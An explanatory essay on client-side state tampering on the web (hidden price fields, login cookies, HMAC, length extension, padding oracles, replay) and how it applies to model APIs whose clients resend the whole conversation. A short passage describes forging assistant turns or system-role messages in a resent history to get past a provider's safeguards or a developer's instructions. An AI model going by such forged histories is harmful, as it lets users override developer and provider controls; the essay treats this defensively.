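# Client-side state tampering on the web and the integrity of conversations in model APIs

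## Why servers let clients hold state, on the web and in model APIs

Client-side state tampering is the alteration of data that a server needs later but leaves with the client, usually a web browser, which sends it back with the next request. This data can include the contents of a shopping basket, a login or the price on an order form. The user controls the machine that stores the data, so a server that acts on it without checking it may be using values the user has changed. Web developers encountered this problem in the 1990s. Their remedies have included cryptographic tags on the data, sessions stored on the server and signed tokens, and each has had its own failures.

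Large language models have brought the pattern back. A model API is the interface through which a company's software sends text to a model such as Claude or GPT and receives a reply. In the simplest arrangement, the provider doesn't store the conversation between calls. The calling program sends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier answers, and the model continues from there. The conversation is therefore also client-held state, and anyone who can edit it can change the history the model works from. How much of the web's experience applies here depends on who holds the conversation and what they may rightly do to it.

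### State on a stateless protocol

*HTTP/1.1*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) 2022 standard, describes HTTP, which browsers and web servers use to exchange messages, as "a stateless application-level request/response protocol". Stateless means that each request is independent of the others. In *HTTP Cookies*, a history by a co-editor of the early cookie standards, Kristol (2001) traces this to the way browsers originally connected. The browser opened a connection, sent a request, received a response and disconnected, so the server treated every request as the client's first. Browsers later began to reuse connections, but the IETF still forbids applications to assume that two requests are related because they arrived on the same connection.

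This is not a problem for a site that only serves documents, but a shop has to know what is in the basket when the customer moves to the next page. Some early workarounds wrote the information into the page itself, either in the URLs of its links or in hidden form fields, which the browser does not display but submits with the rest of the form. In August 1994, Hayles (1994), a developer at the University of Leicester, recommended hidden fields on a mailing list for storing status. The person who had asked wondered whether the feature was undocumented, and Hayles had heard that some browsers were displaying the fields. By the time of HTML 4, using hidden fields this way was ordinary practice. W3C's *Forms*, a chapter of that specification, describes hidden controls as generally used to carry information between otherwise unconnected exchanges.

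Cookies arrived in September 1994 with the first public version of Netscape's browser, after a Netscape customer asked for a way to keep state. The server includes a short piece of text in a line of its response, and the browser stores the text and returns it with later requests to the same site. Netscape's original specification, *Persistent Client State HTTP Cookies*, lists shopping first among the new applications that cookies made possible. Its sample cookies record a customer's name and a product's part number.

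In that example the cookie holds the data itself. A cookie can instead hold a session identifier, a random string that points to a record on the server, as in the first example in *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), a later cookie standard. Editing a part number stored in the cookie changes the order, whereas an edited identifier points to no record unless it happens to match somebody else's.

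The early argument over cookies was about visibility rather than tampering. In April 1995 Paul Burchard objected on a mailing list to storing shopping baskets in cookies, because shoppers should be able to see at all times what they have collected. Andreessen (1995), writing from Netscape, replied that the server could generate a page showing the basket whenever the customer clicked, and that with an encrypted session "it can be totally safe as well". Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers out, but it doesn't stop the customer from changing the cookie. Kristol describes an implied contract under which a cooperating client returns the cookie verbatim, and counts it as an advantage of cookies that users could reach them less easily than form fields. But the cookie is still on the user's own computer, so tampering is only less convenient.

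### What the server gains and gives up

Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the HTTP standard, made the case for statelessness in *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, a chapter of a 2000 dissertation that has shaped the design of web APIs ever since. Under REST, every request must contain all the information needed to understand it, and session state stays entirely on the client. The server can therefore free its resources as soon as it has answered, which lets it handle more clients. Recovery from partial failures is also easier. If one machine in a group crashes between two requests, another can take the next one, because the crashed machine held nothing that request needs. A monitoring system can also interpret each request without looking at any others.

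Fielding names two drawbacks of letting clients hold state. Clients repeatedly send the same data, and the server has less control over the application's behaviour, which now depends on many versions of client software handling the state correctly. Fielding attributes this loss of control to differences between client implementations, but a client that deliberately mishandles the state exploits the same dependence.

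### What a request to a model API contains

A language model computes each reply from the text it receives and, unless retrained, keeps nothing from one call to the next. Other software therefore has to store the conversation and send it to the model again with each call. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with each request. Both companies also offer to store the conversation themselves.

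The request has three main parts. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. Tool definitions describe functions, such as an order lookup, that the developer's program can run at the model's request. The list of messages holds the conversation, and each message has content and a role, which labels its supposed author as the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. An older Anthropic interface took the entire conversation as one string, with the words "Human" and "Assistant" marking the speakers. The current format puts each message's role in a separate field, but the sender still fills in that field.

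Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot on its website. A customer has asked about returning a lamp, the chatbot has answered, and the customer now wants to return it. At this third turn, the provider's server receives roughly the following:

| Part of the request | What it holds | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions to help with orders and apply the shop's returns policy | The shop's developer |
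| Tool definitions | One function, which looks up an order by its number | The shop's developer |
| Message 1, role "user" | A question about returning a lamp | The customer |
| Message 2, role "assistant" | The answer that the shop accepts returns for 30 days | The model, in reply to the previous request |
| Message 3, role "user" | A request to start the return | The customer |

The right-hand column is for the reader and is not part of the data. The server receives message 2 with the label "assistant", which the sender wrote. The sender also labels the highest-ranking instructions. Recent Claude models accept a message with the system role partway through the list, and Anthropic gives it the same authority as the system prompt at the top.

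If the client resends the whole conversation each time, and no tools are used, the *k*th request carries *k* messages from the user and *k* − 1 replies from the model, or 2*k* − 1 messages in all. Over *n* requests that adds up to 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*² messages. After 20 requests the client has sent 400 messages for a conversation that, with the last reply, contains 40. This is Fielding's repetitive data on a larger scale. If the provider stores the conversation, the developer can send only a pointer to the previous response. That reduces transmission, but the earlier text still has to go into the model, and OpenAI bills for all of it.

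In exchange, the developer controls the history. Anthropic tells developers, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude," and lets them write such messages themselves. OpenAI's guide likewise shows how to construct a past conversation by hand, using a knock-knock joke in which the programmer has typed the assistant's "Who's there?" into the code. A developer may do this to show the model examples of the desired answers, drop parts of a long exchange that no longer matter, or continue a conversation that began with another model. Anthropic's models after the 4.5 generation reject requests that end with a half-written assistant reply for the model to complete, but they still accept developer-written assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

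### Integrity, authenticity, freshness and confidentiality

"Tampering" covers several different failures, and different remedies prevent different ones. Security engineers distinguish four properties, and both the basket and the conversation can lose any of them.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since an authorised party produced it. Kristol observed that a user could easily capture a URL or the fields of a form, edit the text and resubmit it. A basket that records the lamp's price in a hidden field therefore lacks integrity, as does a conversation in which the customer can change the chatbot's "30 days" to 90. Integrity has to cover the whole list as well as each message. The conversation has changed if message 2 disappears from the table above, even though every remaining message is exactly as its author wrote it.

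Authenticity means that the data comes from the party it is attributed to. It fails when a basket contains a discount that the shop never granted, or when a conversation contains a forged turn, a message under the role of someone who did not write it, such as an assistant reply that the model never gave. Authenticity and integrity usually come together, and a message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key, lets a server check both. They are still distinct, because a customer's sentence moved word for word under the assistant's label is unchanged but attributed to the wrong author.

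A genuine basket can also lack freshness, meaning that it is out of date. Kristol noted that when state travels in pages, clicking the browser's Back button restores the basket as it stood on the earlier page, and items the customer has added since then vanish. Deliberately sending back old, unedited data that would still pass every check on its origin is called replay. A customer could likewise send back the conversation as it stood before the chatbot confirmed a refund.

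An old basket is nearly always a mistake, but many chat applications let people return to an earlier message, rewrite it and continue from there. A rule that refused every old history would prevent this.

Confidentiality means that only the intended readers can read the data. A shopping basket stored in a cookie shows one person's shopping to whoever uses the computer next. A conversation stored in the browser can expose more, because it may include the developer's instructions or database results that the customer should not see.

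### The end user's side and the developer's side

All of these definitions depend on who counts as an authorised party or an intended reader. A chatbot involves at least three candidates: the provider that runs the model, the developer who builds a product on it and the end user who types into the product. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) traced the path of a message through 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. The browser sends the message to the website's own server or to the plugin company's server, which passes it on to the model provider. The conversation history can stay in the browser, on the intermediate server or with the provider. Client-held state can therefore cross two boundaries, with the browser as the client at the first and the intermediate server as the client at the second.

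The developer's application can't trust the end user's client, because anyone who can open the shop's website can send it a request. The customer is entitled to write only their own messages in the list. The system prompt belongs to the developer, the replies come from the model, and tool results come from the shop's systems. The web's old rule for the basket therefore also applies to a history held in the browser, and the server should either check what comes back or not send it out at all.

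At the boundary between the developer and the provider, the client is a paying customer. Anthropic requires a secret API key with every request, which authenticates the customer's account but does not show who wrote each message. The developer writes the system prompt and tool definitions, runs the tools and reports their results, and may also write assistant messages. A provider that rejected every history its model had not produced word for word would therefore reject a lot of ordinary work.

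Whether the provider can trust this customer depends on the kind of attack. In prompt injection, someone gets instructions to a model against the wishes of the application's developer. Kaya and colleagues treat the provider and developer as trusted in this case, and the end user or outside data as the threat. For jailbreaking, which aims to get past the provider's own safeguards, they count only a trusted provider and an untrusted user. An API customer can be that user, since anyone with a key can write an entire conversation history without going through an application. A made-up assistant reply has the same form whether it is a harmless example or a false record of the model agreeing to a request.

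A request also crosses these boundaries in sequence, first from the customer's browser to the shop's server and then from the server to the model provider. If the shop's server forwards a history from the browser without checking it, a customer's forgery reaches the provider under the shop's valid key, and the provider cannot distinguish it from a history the developer was entitled to write.

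## Hidden form fields and home-made login cookies

Many early web shops stored order details, including the price, in hidden form fields. *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000), an alert from Internet Security Systems' X-Force research team, listed eleven shopping-cart programs in which customers could change that price.

In a shop that ran one of these programs, the page for a lamp might hold the lamp's name, weight, product number and price in hidden fields. When a customer added the lamp to the basket, the browser submitted all of them, and the program copied the price it received into its order database or into the invoice it emailed to the merchant. The page was on the customer's computer, so the customer could edit the price before submitting it. Hidden discount fields and links with the price in the URL had the same weakness. A merchant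 who read every invoice could still catch a suspiciously low price, but a shop that charged cards automatically might complete the sale before anyone looked.

ISS had contacted the vendors before it published. One had finished securing its product, seven had modified theirs and three had supplied no information about a fix. But patches didn't reach every shop. According to eWeek's *E-Commerce Insecurity*, many sites did not know they were vulnerable, in some cases because outside contractors had built them. In May 2000 Elias Levy wrote on the security mailing list Bugtraq that a newly reported hole in Cart32, one of the seven modified products, was the same as the flaw ISS had reported or similar to it. ISS had published too little detail for him to be sure which.

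Some vendors kept the price in the form and tried to prevent tampering by checking where the form had come from. Browsers usually send a Referer header with the address of the page that led to the request, and a shop can refuse orders that did not start on its own pages. But the browser supplies this header too, so the check uses one client-supplied value to verify another. ISS found that the programs it tested accepted orders with no Referer. Later that year, Delphis Consulting's *Price modification possible in CyberOffice Shopping Cart* (2000) described another program that accepted zero and negative prices. The program's vendor replied that a setting introduced six months earlier, which checked the Referer, solved the problem. Delphis considered the setting easy to bypass.

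The fix that worked was to stop reading the price from the form. When a Bugtraq member reported the same flaw in InstantShop in October 2000, JJ Halans of its vendor, Element, answered within days: "We do get the price from the database now". The browser still sends the customer's choice of item, and the server looks up the price.

This practice took years to spread. *Theft From Online Shopping Carts* (White, 2020) reports that 23 of 123 online cart demonstrations checked in early 2008 (18.7%) still sent a price from the browser. White did not go through the checkout, so some of those carts may have detected a changed price at that stage. By 2020 White, who tests websites for a security consultancy, found the flaw "very uncommon" because most carts sent only a product number and a quantity.

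Quantities need checking too. One food company's site rejected a negative number of hamburgers but accepted negative numbers of toppings, which let a tester working with the company's permission get an $8 hamburger for less than $1. Looking up the price of each topping would not have prevented this, because the error was in the quantities.

### The MIT survey of login cookies

A site also has to keep track of who has logged in. After checking a password, it gives the browser an authenticator, a piece of data that the browser returns with each request in place of the password. Sites usually put it in a cookie. A user who can forge a valid authenticator for somebody else's account can use that account without the password.

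In *Dos and Don'ts of Client Authentication on the Web* (2001), Fu, Sit and two colleagues at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science examined how 27 sites handled client authentication. Fu later explained to students in *Web User Authentication* (2002) that the team created guest accounts, collected sample authenticators and public information such as usernames, and observed how the authenticators changed when they varied the inputs. They did not eavesdrop on anyone's traffic.

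The researchers weakened the authentication on two sites, gained unauthorised access to eight and extracted from one the secret key it used to make authenticators. They got into the eight with little more than the access any visitor had. The three counts may overlap, so they can't be added up. The survey was informal and doesn't estimate how many sites across the web were insecure.

Sites could already use HTTP's own password mechanism, but browsers gave it an inflexible interface and sites wanted something more pleasant. SSL, the encryption protocol then used for secure pages, could identify users by digital certificates, but hardly anyone outside large organisations used them. SSL was also much slower. Fu's lecture gives a rate of 11 new connections per second over SSL, compared with 1,493 over plain HTTP. Many sites therefore designed their own schemes, often without a security specialist.

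HighSchoolAlumni.com identified users by an ID number and an email address in a cookie, with no cryptography to show that the site had issued it. Both values were available in the site's public alumni database. FatBrain.com, a bookseller, numbered its login sessions in sequence, so one customer could work out another's number. FatBrain's use of SSL hid the numbers from eavesdroppers but didn't make them harder to guess. An intruder who got into a customer's account pages this way could then obtain the password that protected purchases.

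The mobile phone company SprintPCS encrypted the login but did not tell the browser to send the resulting cookie only over encrypted connections, so an eavesdropper could copy it when the customer later visited the main page. Fu's lecture lists these cases along with a shop that put prices in hidden fields. Fu describes the shop's error as trusting users not to modify the form.

### The interrogative adversary

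An attacker could exploit most of these failures just by sending requests to the site. Fu and colleagues called such an attacker the interrogative adversary, who can send a web server a reasonable number of requests and choose each one based on earlier responses, but can't see other people's traffic. Their eavesdropping adversary can also read that traffic, and their active adversary can both read and change it.

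A public login system gives anyone these powers. It has to accept or refuse every cookie it receives, and the sender learns something from each response about which cookies are valid. If registration is open, a visitor can also create accounts under chosen usernames and receive a genuine authenticator for each. Cryptographers call this an adaptive chosen-message attack and expect a good authentication code to withstand it. Requiring a credit card to register would slow the attacker down, but Fu and colleagues assumed no such obstacle.

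Keeping the authenticator's format secret gives little protection against this adversary, who can compare samples and infer how the site makes them. The researchers worked out the *Wall Street Journal*'s format this way.

The severity of a forgery depends on how much choice the attacker has over whom to impersonate. In an existential forgery, the attacker can make a valid authenticator for at least one user but can't choose which, which is enough to read a subscription site without paying. In a selective forgery, the attacker can choose the user and so get into that person's email or bank account. In a total break, the attacker recovers the site's secret key and can make authenticators for any user.

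### How the *Wall Street Journal*'s cookie failed

WSJ.com suffered a total break. Its login cookie contained the username followed by a short tag, which the server computed from the username and a secret string. Fu and colleagues thought the tag was probably meant to work as a message authentication code, which a user could not make for another username without the secret.

WSJ.com computed the tag with `crypt()`, a Unix function for scrambling passwords, which ignores everything after the first eight characters of its input. The input was the username followed by the secret, so the secret had no effect on the tag if the username had eight characters or more. Anyone who knew the format could compute the tag for such a user, and two usernames with the same first eight characters had the same tag.

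The cut-off also exposed the secret. Fu and colleagues found that they could guess it one character at a time, using the site's responses to check each guess. With 128 possible values for each of eight characters, guessing the whole string at once could take 128⁸, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, attempts, while guessing each character separately takes at most 128 × 8 = 1,024. At one request per second, this cut the maximum time from about two billion years to 17 minutes.

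The secret was a date. The site had meant to change it regularly but never did.

Separately, WSJ.com did not enforce its cookie's 11-hour lifetime, relying instead on the browser to delete the cookie on time. The researchers kept theirs working indefinitely, because the tag did not cover an expiry time and the server didn't check one. The authenticator also stayed the same when a user changed their password, so a user whose cookie was stolen could not lock the thief out.

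Against the interrogative adversary, this was weaker than HTTP's basic password mechanism, which uses no cryptography. That mechanism sends the actual password with every request, so an eavesdropper can steal it, but someone who can only query the site has no shortcut for guessing it.

Javeh Saleh, WSJ.com's vice president of technology, had joined only five weeks before he explained the decision to the researchers. In the account quoted in Fu's lecture, he attributed it to pressure to get to market and a lack of clear security requirements. The team had tried a better algorithm but hit a bug it couldn't fix, so it used another that worked, although the architect in charge knew the replacement's shortcomings. The study recommended using a well-tested message authentication code and proposed a cookie scheme based on one.

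### What to look up and what to check

A code of this kind could also protect a price in a hidden field. The server would send a tag with the price and reject the order if the two no longer matched. ISS recommended a version of this technique by Lincoln Stein in its 2000 alert, and another Bugtraq member suggested something similar for InstantShop. Mike Glover replied that it would be better "not to pass prices through forms at all". If the shop raises the price of the lamp, a customer can replay the old price with its old tag, and the two will still match. The shop could prevent this by changing its secret whenever a price went up, but that adds a step to every increase. If the server looks up the price instead, it always uses the current one.

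The remedy therefore depends on where the correct value comes from. If the server already has the value or can work it out, it should ignore the client's copy. Values that the client decides have to come from the client. The server may also create values and leave them with the client to avoid storing them, provided it can check them when they return.

| Value in a request | Who decides it | What the server should do |
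|---|---|---|
| Price of the lamp | The shop | Look it up and ignore any price the browser sends |
| Number of lamps | The customer | Accept it if it is a positive whole number within the shop's limits |
| Username in a login cookie | The server, at login | Accept it only with a valid tag |
| Time at which the login expires | The server, at login | Cover it with the same tag and compare it with the server's clock |

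A chatbot's conversation mixes these cases. The shop can take the system prompt from its own files, just as it looks up a price, but it can't recompute the model's earlier replies as it would a total, because running the model again may produce different wording. It has to keep its own copy of each reply or check the one that comes back, and some website chatbot plugins do neither.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on web security, applies the stricter rule to shops. Its *Test Payment Functionality* advises developers to handle all pricing on the server and let the client send only item IDs and quantities. The server should then validate what it receives, including checking for negative numbers, and make sure customers can't take payment steps out of order.

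General guidance on client-held state advises against it but allows exceptions if the state is protected. GCVE's *CWE 642*, a copy of an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends storing state only on the server. If some of it must stay with the client, the entry calls for encryption and integrity checking, and suggests using a message authentication code. OWASP's *Input and Output Architecture*, an item from an earlier edition of its security standard, similarly recommends that applications avoid exchanging serialized data (program objects converted into a form that can be sent and rebuilt) with untrusted clients, or else protect its integrity.

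Even a price sometimes has to pass through the customer's browser. Many shops use a separate company, called a payment gateway, to take card details, and some send it the amount in a form that the customer's browser submits. The gateway has no access to the shop's price list, so it can't look the amount up. OWASP notes that some gateways therefore have the shop attach a tag, computed from the transaction details and a secret value, which the gateway verifies before taking payment. Some gateways accept payments without a tag by default, so the shop also has to make sure its gateway requires one.

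## Message authentication codes on data the browser keeps

A message authentication code (MAC) lets a server store data in a login cookie and detect any change when the browser returns the cookie. The server sends the data with a short tag that it computes from the data and a secret key.

### Making and checking a tag

A MAC function computes a tag from a key and a message. The key is a random string that only the server knows, and the message is the data to protect, written as an exact sequence of bytes. The same key and message always produce the same tag. Without the key, nobody should be able to find the right tag for a new message, not even the interrogative adversary, who can collect tags for many messages of their choosing.

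To check a returned cookie, the server recomputes the tag from the cookie's message and its own key, then compares the result with the tag in the cookie. If they differ, the cookie has changed since the server issued it, and the server rejects the whole cookie.

The way a server compares tags matters because ordinary string comparison stops at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer when the beginning of a tag is right. An attacker who could measure that difference might work out a valid tag piece by piece, much as the MIT researchers recovered the *Wall Street Journal*'s secret one character at a time. A constant-time comparison checks the whole tag even after a mismatch, so its running time doesn't reveal how much of the tag was right.

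A MAC doesn't hide the message. Anyone who holds the key can make tags as well as check them, as Fu and colleagues pointed out about Microsoft Passport, a login service of the time that appeared to share a separate key with each participating site. This isn't a drawback for a cookie, because the same server makes and checks the tag. When one organisation issues data and others check it, a digital signature lets the others check the data without being able to sign it. With either method, anyone who steals the key used to make the tags or signatures can forge any data the server would accept.

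### The HMAC construction

The usual choice for cookies is HMAC, which builds a MAC out of an existing hash function. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, and changing the input in any way changes the output unpredictably. It has no key, so anyone can compute it. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, added a key by running the hash twice:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ opad) ∥ H((*K* ⊕ ipad) ∥ *m*))

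H is the hash function, *K* the key and *m* the message. The symbol ∥ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ is exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The server first extends the key with zeros to fill one block of the hash function's input, which is 64 bytes for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. It then combines the extended key with the constants ipad and opad to make two different keys. Each constant is a single byte (36 and 5C in hexadecimal, respectively) repeated to fill a block. The inner hash covers the first key and the message. The outer hash covers the second key and the inner result, and only its output leaves the server.

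One of the published test cases uses MD5, the key "Jefe" and the message "what do ya want for nothing?". The tag is 750c783e6ab0b503eaa86e310a5db738, which is 128 bits written as 32 hexadecimal digits. A random guess at the tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) of being right. A real key should be random and at least as long as the hash output. An application may shorten the tag, but Krawczyk and colleagues recommend keeping at least half of it and never fewer than 80 bits.

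The strongest attack on HMAC that its designers knew of would need about 2⁶⁴ tags made with the same key, if the hash output is 128 bits long. They estimated that processing that much data over a one-gigabit connection would take 250,000 years. They also designed HMAC so that a better hash function could replace a weakened one. The security guide for Ruby on Rails 7.0, a framework for building web applications, explains how to do this for cookies. The site makes new tags with SHA-256 but temporarily accepts old ones made with SHA-1, and it rewrites each old cookie when its owner next visits. *Message Authentication Codes*, from the US standards agency NIST, still lists HMAC as one of three approved general-purpose MACs.

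### The MIT cookie scheme

The login cookie that Fu and colleagues proposed uses HMAC:

exp=*t*&data=*s*&digest=MAC*ₖ*(exp=*t*&data=*s*)

Here *t* is the time the login expires, in seconds since the start of 1970, and *s* is whatever the server wants to remember about the user. The tag, which they called the digest, covers both values, their labels, and the separator between them.

Suppose user 1042 logs in to the lamp shop at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2026, and the shop lets logins last an hour. The expiry time is midnight, or 1798761600. The server computes a tag over "exp=1798761600&data=1042" and sends the browser that text with the tag attached. What happens next depends on what comes back, and when:

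| What the server receives | Time | Tag | Expiry time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cookie as issued | 23:30 | Matches | Not reached | Accept |
| User number changed to 1043 | 23:30 | Does not match | Not reached | Reject |
| Expiry time moved a day later | 00:30 | Does not match | Not reached | Reject |
| The cookie as issued | 00:30 | Matches | Passed | Reject |
| A stolen copy of the cookie as issued | 23:45 | Matches | Not reached | Accept |

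WSJ.com's cookie would have failed the third and fourth tests because its tag covered no expiry time. The last row shows a limit of the scheme, which Fu and colleagues designed to stop the interrogative adversary. They recommended encrypting the connection to protect against eavesdroppers.

The server needs to store only the key, however many users it has, and any other machine with the key can check the cookie without a shared database. In the researchers' tests, the scheme added 1.2 milliseconds to a request, compared with about 90 for setting up a new SSL connection. But the data in the cookie is readable, so they advised against putting anything sensitive there. The server also can't end one user's login early. It can tell the browser to delete the cookie, but a saved copy works until it expires. Changing the key invalidates every cookie, so all users have to log in again.

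Developers adopted the idea quickly. Ng (2003) wrote in *Maybe It's Snake Oil All the Way Down*, a June post to a cryptography mailing list, that "HMAC'ing cookies are getting popular" and mentioned having written a Python version of the MIT scheme. In most of the failures that followed, the cryptographic functions were sound, but developers gave them the wrong input, replaced them with something simpler or left them out.

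### Fields joined without separators

WordPress, the blogging software, adopted a cookie of this kind in version 2.5, in 2008. Its developers drew on the MIT paper and a later one, partly in response to a flaw that Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, had reported the year before. That flaw let anyone who could read a site's user database make login cookies. Light Blue Touchpaper's *WordPress 2.5 cookie integrity protection vulnerability* (2008) describes another flaw, which Murdoch found in the new source code.

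The cookie held a username, an expiry time and a tag, separated by vertical bars. WordPress computed the tag from the username and expiry time joined without a separator, so the MAC input did not show where the username ended. For example, a user named "12" with expiry time 345 and a user named "1" with expiry time 2345 both produce the input "12345", and so have the same tag. A user could therefore move the boundary between the two fields in the cookie, and the tag would still match.

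WordPress 2.5 used HMAC to tag bytes that could be read in two ways. Murdoch (2008) reported in *Wordpress 2.5 Cookie Integrity Protection Vulnerability* that, on a blog with open registration, this ambiguity let a newcomer become an administrator and from there run code on the web server. HMAC had worked as designed, since it guarantees only that the bytes are the ones the server tagged.

Murdoch notified WordPress on 22 April 2008, and version 2.5.1 fixed the flaw three days later. Blogs that could not update at once could close registration. The general fix is to encode the fields so that each string can come from only one set of values. A separator works if it can't occur inside a field, and recording the length of each field works whatever the fields contain. Fu and colleagues had warned of this ambiguity in 2001, noting that "usernameaccess" could be "username" followed by "access"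 or "user" followed by "nameaccess". WordPress had taken its design from their paper but left out this precaution.

### A plain hash in place of a MAC

A developer who needs a keyed tag but has only a hash function might hash the secret and the message together. The output resembles a MAC and doesn't reveal the secret. Flickr, the photo-sharing site, protected its API this way. It issued each outside application an eight-byte secret, and an application acting for a logged-in user had to attach a "signature" to every call, computed from the secret and the call's parameters.

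Rizzo announced in *MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr and others* (September 2009) that he and Thai Duong had found a way to make valid signatures without the secret. MD5 and several related functions read their input one block at a time, carry a running result from each block to the next, and output the last result as the hash. Anyone who has the hash can therefore continue the calculation with further data. If the secret came at the start of the input, its effect is already in the hash, so they can do this without knowing the secret. This technique, called length extension, let an attacker who had one genuine signature make a valid one for a longer request, and so send requests in the name of any application that used Flickr's API.

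HMAC prevents this by applying a second, outer hash, so the server never gives out the inner hash's result, which an attacker would need. CVE Find's *CAPEC-461*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, cites the Flickr case and gives one remedy, a proper MAC function such as HMAC. Fu and colleagues had recommended HMAC eight years earlier because it withstands many attacks that defeat simpler constructions.

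Flickr acknowledged the problem within days and told the researchers on 23 September that it would deploy a fix that week. Duong and Rizzo also named ten other services whose documentation described the same signing process, though they had not tested them. Remember The Milk, one of the ten, investigated and said it wasn't vulnerable. Vimeo tried to keep its hash and add a rule about which parameter had to come first, but an attacker could obey the rule and still append data.

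### Encryption without authentication

Encrypting a cookie is meant to stop the user from reading it, but encryption alone may not stop them from reading it or usefully changing it. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that a user might be able to do both when the cookie is encrypted in CBC mode, a common form of encryption.

Many ciphers encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size, so the sender fills the last block with extra bytes, called padding, in a set pattern. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the pattern and removes the padding. In CBC, the method of linking blocks that Vaudenay studied, each encrypted block affects how the next one decrypts, so an attacker who changes one block changes the decrypted text of the next in a controlled way. The altered message usually ends in invalid padding, and the receiver sends an error. Whether the padding is valid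 depends on the hidden text, so each response from such a server, called a padding oracle, reveals a little about that text.

Vaudenay calculated that about 1,024 such responses are enough on average to recover the text of an eight-byte block, even though there are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible blocks. So few are needed because the attacker can test one piece at a time, as with WSJ.com's secret.

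Several protocols of the day were vulnerable to this attack, to different degrees. WTLS, a security protocol for mobile phones, reported padding errors in readable warnings and continued the session. TLS, the successor to SSL, ended the session after one such error, which made the attack much less practical. TLS messages carried a MAC, but the sender computed it before adding the padding, so the receiver had to process the padding before it could check the MAC. In SSH2, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, the optional MAC also covered the padding, so the receiver could check the MAC first and discard an altered message before processing its padding.

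Vaudenay at first thought that adding authentication would be overkill. He considered several repairs that don't work, including encrypting everything twice and putting an ordinary hash of the message inside the encryption. David Wagner found an attack on the hash method, and Vaudenay eventually favored authenticating the padded message and checking its authenticity before its padding. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, found that other popular kinds of padding failed in the same way and argued that encryption should routinely include authentication.

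Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET still had the weakness eight years later. It stores a page's "view state", a record of its contents and settings, in a hidden form field, and sites could encrypt it. Microsoft (2010) warned in September that faulty handling of padding errors let an attacker read and tamper with this data. In some versions, the attacker could also retrieve any of the application's files, including its configuration file.

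Microsoft advised sites that could not yet install the update to show the same page for every error. On newer versions, it also suggested adding a random delay, since the time an error took to arrive could reveal its type. These measures only made the responses harder to tell apart. The update removed the cause by "additionally signing all data that is encrypted by ASP.NET", which in this case meant adding a MAC. If the server checks the MAC first, it rejects an altered message in the same way whatever its padding.

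A coding error can defeat a sound design. In April 2026 some customers complained that their applications could no longer decrypt data after an update to .NET, the platform that ASP.NET's successor runs on. While investigating, Microsoft found a worse problem. A data-protection component could compute its HMAC tag over the wrong bytes and then discard the result (Bhandari, 2026, *.NET 10.0.7 Out-of-Band Security Update*). GitLab's *CVE-2026-40372* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, explains that an attacker could forge login cookies and decrypt some protected data, and compares the effect with that of the 2010 flaw.

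Before the component was updated, someone who had logged in with a forged cookie might have asked the application for an API key or a password-reset link, and the application would have issued it with a genuine tag. That API key or link stays valid after the update unless the site also changes its secret keys.

### Old data with a valid tag

A tag shows that the server once issued the data, not that the data is still current, so a MAC alone doesn't prevent replay.

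Ruby on Rails stores session data in a cookie by default, using encryption that also protects the data's integrity. The Rails security guide still warns against keeping a credit balance there. Suppose a customer with 100 credits spends 80. The server issues a new cookie with a balance of 20, but the customer puts a saved copy of the old one back in the browser. The server accepts the balance of 100 because the old cookie is unaltered and still valid. A longer key or a better hash function would not prevent this.

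An expiry time helps only if the old cookie expires before it is replayed. Until then, a server that stores no session state can check the cookie only against its key and the clock, so it will still accept a cookie from before the purchase. To detect the replay, the server has to store something, such as a nonce, a random value that is valid for one use. The Rails guide points out that the server must then keep track of which nonces are still valid, and that a site with several servers must share the list among them. Keeping the list in a database would defeat the purpose of storing sessions in cookies, which is to avoid using the database. If the server has to look something up on every request, it could just as well keep the balance in the database and look that up instead.

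The guide recommends keeping the balance in the database and using the cookie only for the logged-in user's ID, which doesn't change when the customer spends money. Shops adopted the same solution for prices in hidden fields.

Rails developers had argued over this since at least March 2007, when James described the credit example on their mailing list in *Replay attacks with cookie session* (2007). One participant replied that new developers shouldn't be expected to do this kind of security analysis themselves, so cookie sessions should either resist replay by default or not be the default. Rails kept cookie sessions as the default and left developers to heed the warning.

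Threatpost's *Security Issue in Ruby on Rails Could Expose Cookies* reported the researcher G.S. McNamara's finding that session cookies in Rails 2.0 to 4.0 remained valid after the user logged out, because the server had no record of the session to delete. Logging out removed the cookie from the user's browser, but a copy that someone else had taken would still work.

### What the tag has to cover

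In most of these cases, the tag authenticates the bytes but not how the server interprets them. Security engineers address this through binding, which means including the context in the tagged message so that the data is valid only in that context.

The tag must cover every field that changes the meaning of the data. If a shop tags the price of a lamp but not its product number, a customer can attach a cheap lamp's price and tag to an expensive one, and the tag will still verify. The tag must also cover the currency and quantity if the price depends on them. In a list, order and completeness can matter too. Separate tags on the messages of a chatbot conversation, for example, would not let the server detect a missing message.

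The tag should cover the user's identity whenever the data is meant for one person. If a tagged discount doesn't name a customer, anyone who obtains it can use it. Fu and colleagues suggested that a site could also bind a login cookie to the user's network address, so that a thief elsewhere couldn't use a stolen copy. They noted that users whose address changed would lose their login. Binding data to a context is only useful if that context stays the same for as long as the honest user needs the data.

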